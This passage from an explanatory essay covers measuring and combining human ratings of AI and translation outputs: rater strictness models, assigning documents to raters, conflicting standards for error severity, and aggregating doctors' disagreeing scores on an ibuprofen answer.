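A stricter rater has a higher c_j. Suppose an answer's quality is 1 and the difficulty of getting a 4 rather than a 3 is 0.5. For a lenient rater with a strictness of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1, so the odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are e¹, or 2.7 to 1. For a strict rater with a strictness of 1, the right-hand side is −0.5 and the odds are 0.6 to 1. The program estimates quality, difficulty and strictness together from the ratings. It can compare two raters who haven't read the same answers, as long as a chain of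 shared answers connects them through other raters.

This simple version assumes that a rater is equally strict with every answer. Brown isn't, so his scores would fit the model badly, and analysts can treat the poor fit as a warning sign. They can also add a term for how strict each rater is on each criterion, as in the hate speech model described earlier. But the model can't show whether Brown's standard is better than his colleagues'.

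### Who should rate what

Assigning answers to raters carefully can prevent some of these problems. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments from professional translators and used them to simulate thousands of smaller studies. They measured the probability that, if one study finds significant differences between systems, a repeat will rank all those systems in the same order.

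The biggest improvement came from giving the same rater every system's translation of a document. In the German data, this roughly doubled the probability of a stable ranking compared with assigning translations without restriction. A rater who is strict, or who dislikes the way financial news is usually translated, then lowers every system's scores alike. Converting ratings to z-scores brought smaller gains, mostly when translations were poorly assigned to raters.

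In the same data, translators' differing standards partly cancelled out over many documents. On a single document, two translators' rankings of the systems had an average rank correlation of only 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. Over all the documents that both had rated, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.85. Experts can therefore disagree about most individual texts and still mostly agree about which system is better, which is evidence against the argument's second premise, at least for rankings.

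Riley and colleagues also found that on a fixed budget, it is better to have one person rate each document than to have two people rate half as many. Suppose a client pays for N ratings, with k ratings per document. Let u be the variance in a system's quality from document to document, and v the variance of the raters' deviations. If those deviations are independent, the variance of the system's average score is

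u / (N/k) + v/N = (ku + v) / N

Raising k from 1 to 2 leaves the rater part unchanged, because the number of ratings is the same, but doubles the document part, because half as many documents are rated. With N = 100 and both variances equal to 1, the total rises from 0.02 to 0.03.

This advice applies when the goal is to rank systems. A client who needs a correct label for each answer still needs several people to rate it, and no client can measure agreement unless at least two people rate some of the same answers. Riley and colleagues also warn that a ranking may be stable but wrong.

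### Different ideas of a serious error

Riley and colleagues also suspected from reading their data that one translator often labelled an error as minor when another labelled it as major. If two translators always differed in this way, a client could convert one's labels into the other's. If they differed only on some kinds of error, such as terminology, the client would need a separate conversion for each kind.

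Iakivchuk (2026), in *Using Model Disagreement to Identify Unstable Regions in MT Evaluation*, looked for conflicting standards of this kind in 34,192 translated segments. Professional evaluators had labeled the worst error in each segment as none, minor or major. Iakivchuk trained a language model to predict these labels and tested it on new segments. He then trained a second model on segments the first got right and a third on segments it got wrong. The second model was correct on 91.3% of other segments from its own group but only 20.8% from the other group. The third was correct on 53.4% from its own group and 15.2% from the other.

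He concludes that the data contain two incompatible but internally consistent ideas of seriousness. But random mistakes by the evaluators could produce much the same pattern. The third model saw only cases in which the first model's answer was wrong, so it could learn to avoid that answer. If it then guessed between the two remaining labels, it would be right about half the time in its own group and never in the other, which isn't far from 53.4% and 15.2%. The study also didn't compare individual evaluators. Having the same people label the same segments would be a better test, and would show whether one person's labels can be converted into another's.

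### Combining the remaining disagreement

Suppose five doctors rate another answer about ibuprofen from 1 to 5. Four give it a 4, and the fifth gives it a 1 because it omits a drug interaction that could harm the patient.

The mean is 3.4, a score that none of the doctors gave. Taking the mean assumes that the doctors are equally trustworthy, that their errors cancel out, and that the difference between 1 and 2 matters as much as the difference between 3 and 4. This is reasonable when comparing models over hundreds of answers, but for a single answer, a possible danger shows up only as a slightly lower score.

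The median is 4. Using the median limits the effect of one careless or eccentric rater, but it also discounts a rater who disagrees with the others and is right, which is risky when experts are looking for rare errors.

If the doctors discuss the answer, the fifth can explain the interaction and the others may change their scores. This assumes that the best argument persuades them, rather than the most senior doctor. The specialists described earlier became much more accurate when they reviewed an AI checker's evidence, so weighing arguments can help. Discussion works best when someone can check the disputed point. If the dispute is about whether an answer is warm enough, the most persistent doctor may simply decide the score.

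A client can also let one person decide. In the study of comments from Bangladesh, a senior validator settled disagreements between two annotators and passed difficult cases to a small panel. The researchers kept both original labels and the final one, so others can see how often the validator overruled an annotator. Letting one person decide makes labels consistent, but that person's standards limit their quality. It makes the most sense when the client wants one particular standard.

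Finally, the client can keep all five scores. Iakivchuk cites work by Davani and colleagues, who trained models to predict each annotator's label separately. On several subjective tasks, these models did at least as well as ones trained on the majority's labels, and their uncertainty reflected how much annotators disagreed. Keeping the scores assumes that disagreement contains information, which is likely if the doctors have different views of good care and less likely if one was tired. The client can't tell which it was from the scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, so it also needs to keep the fifth doctor's reason.
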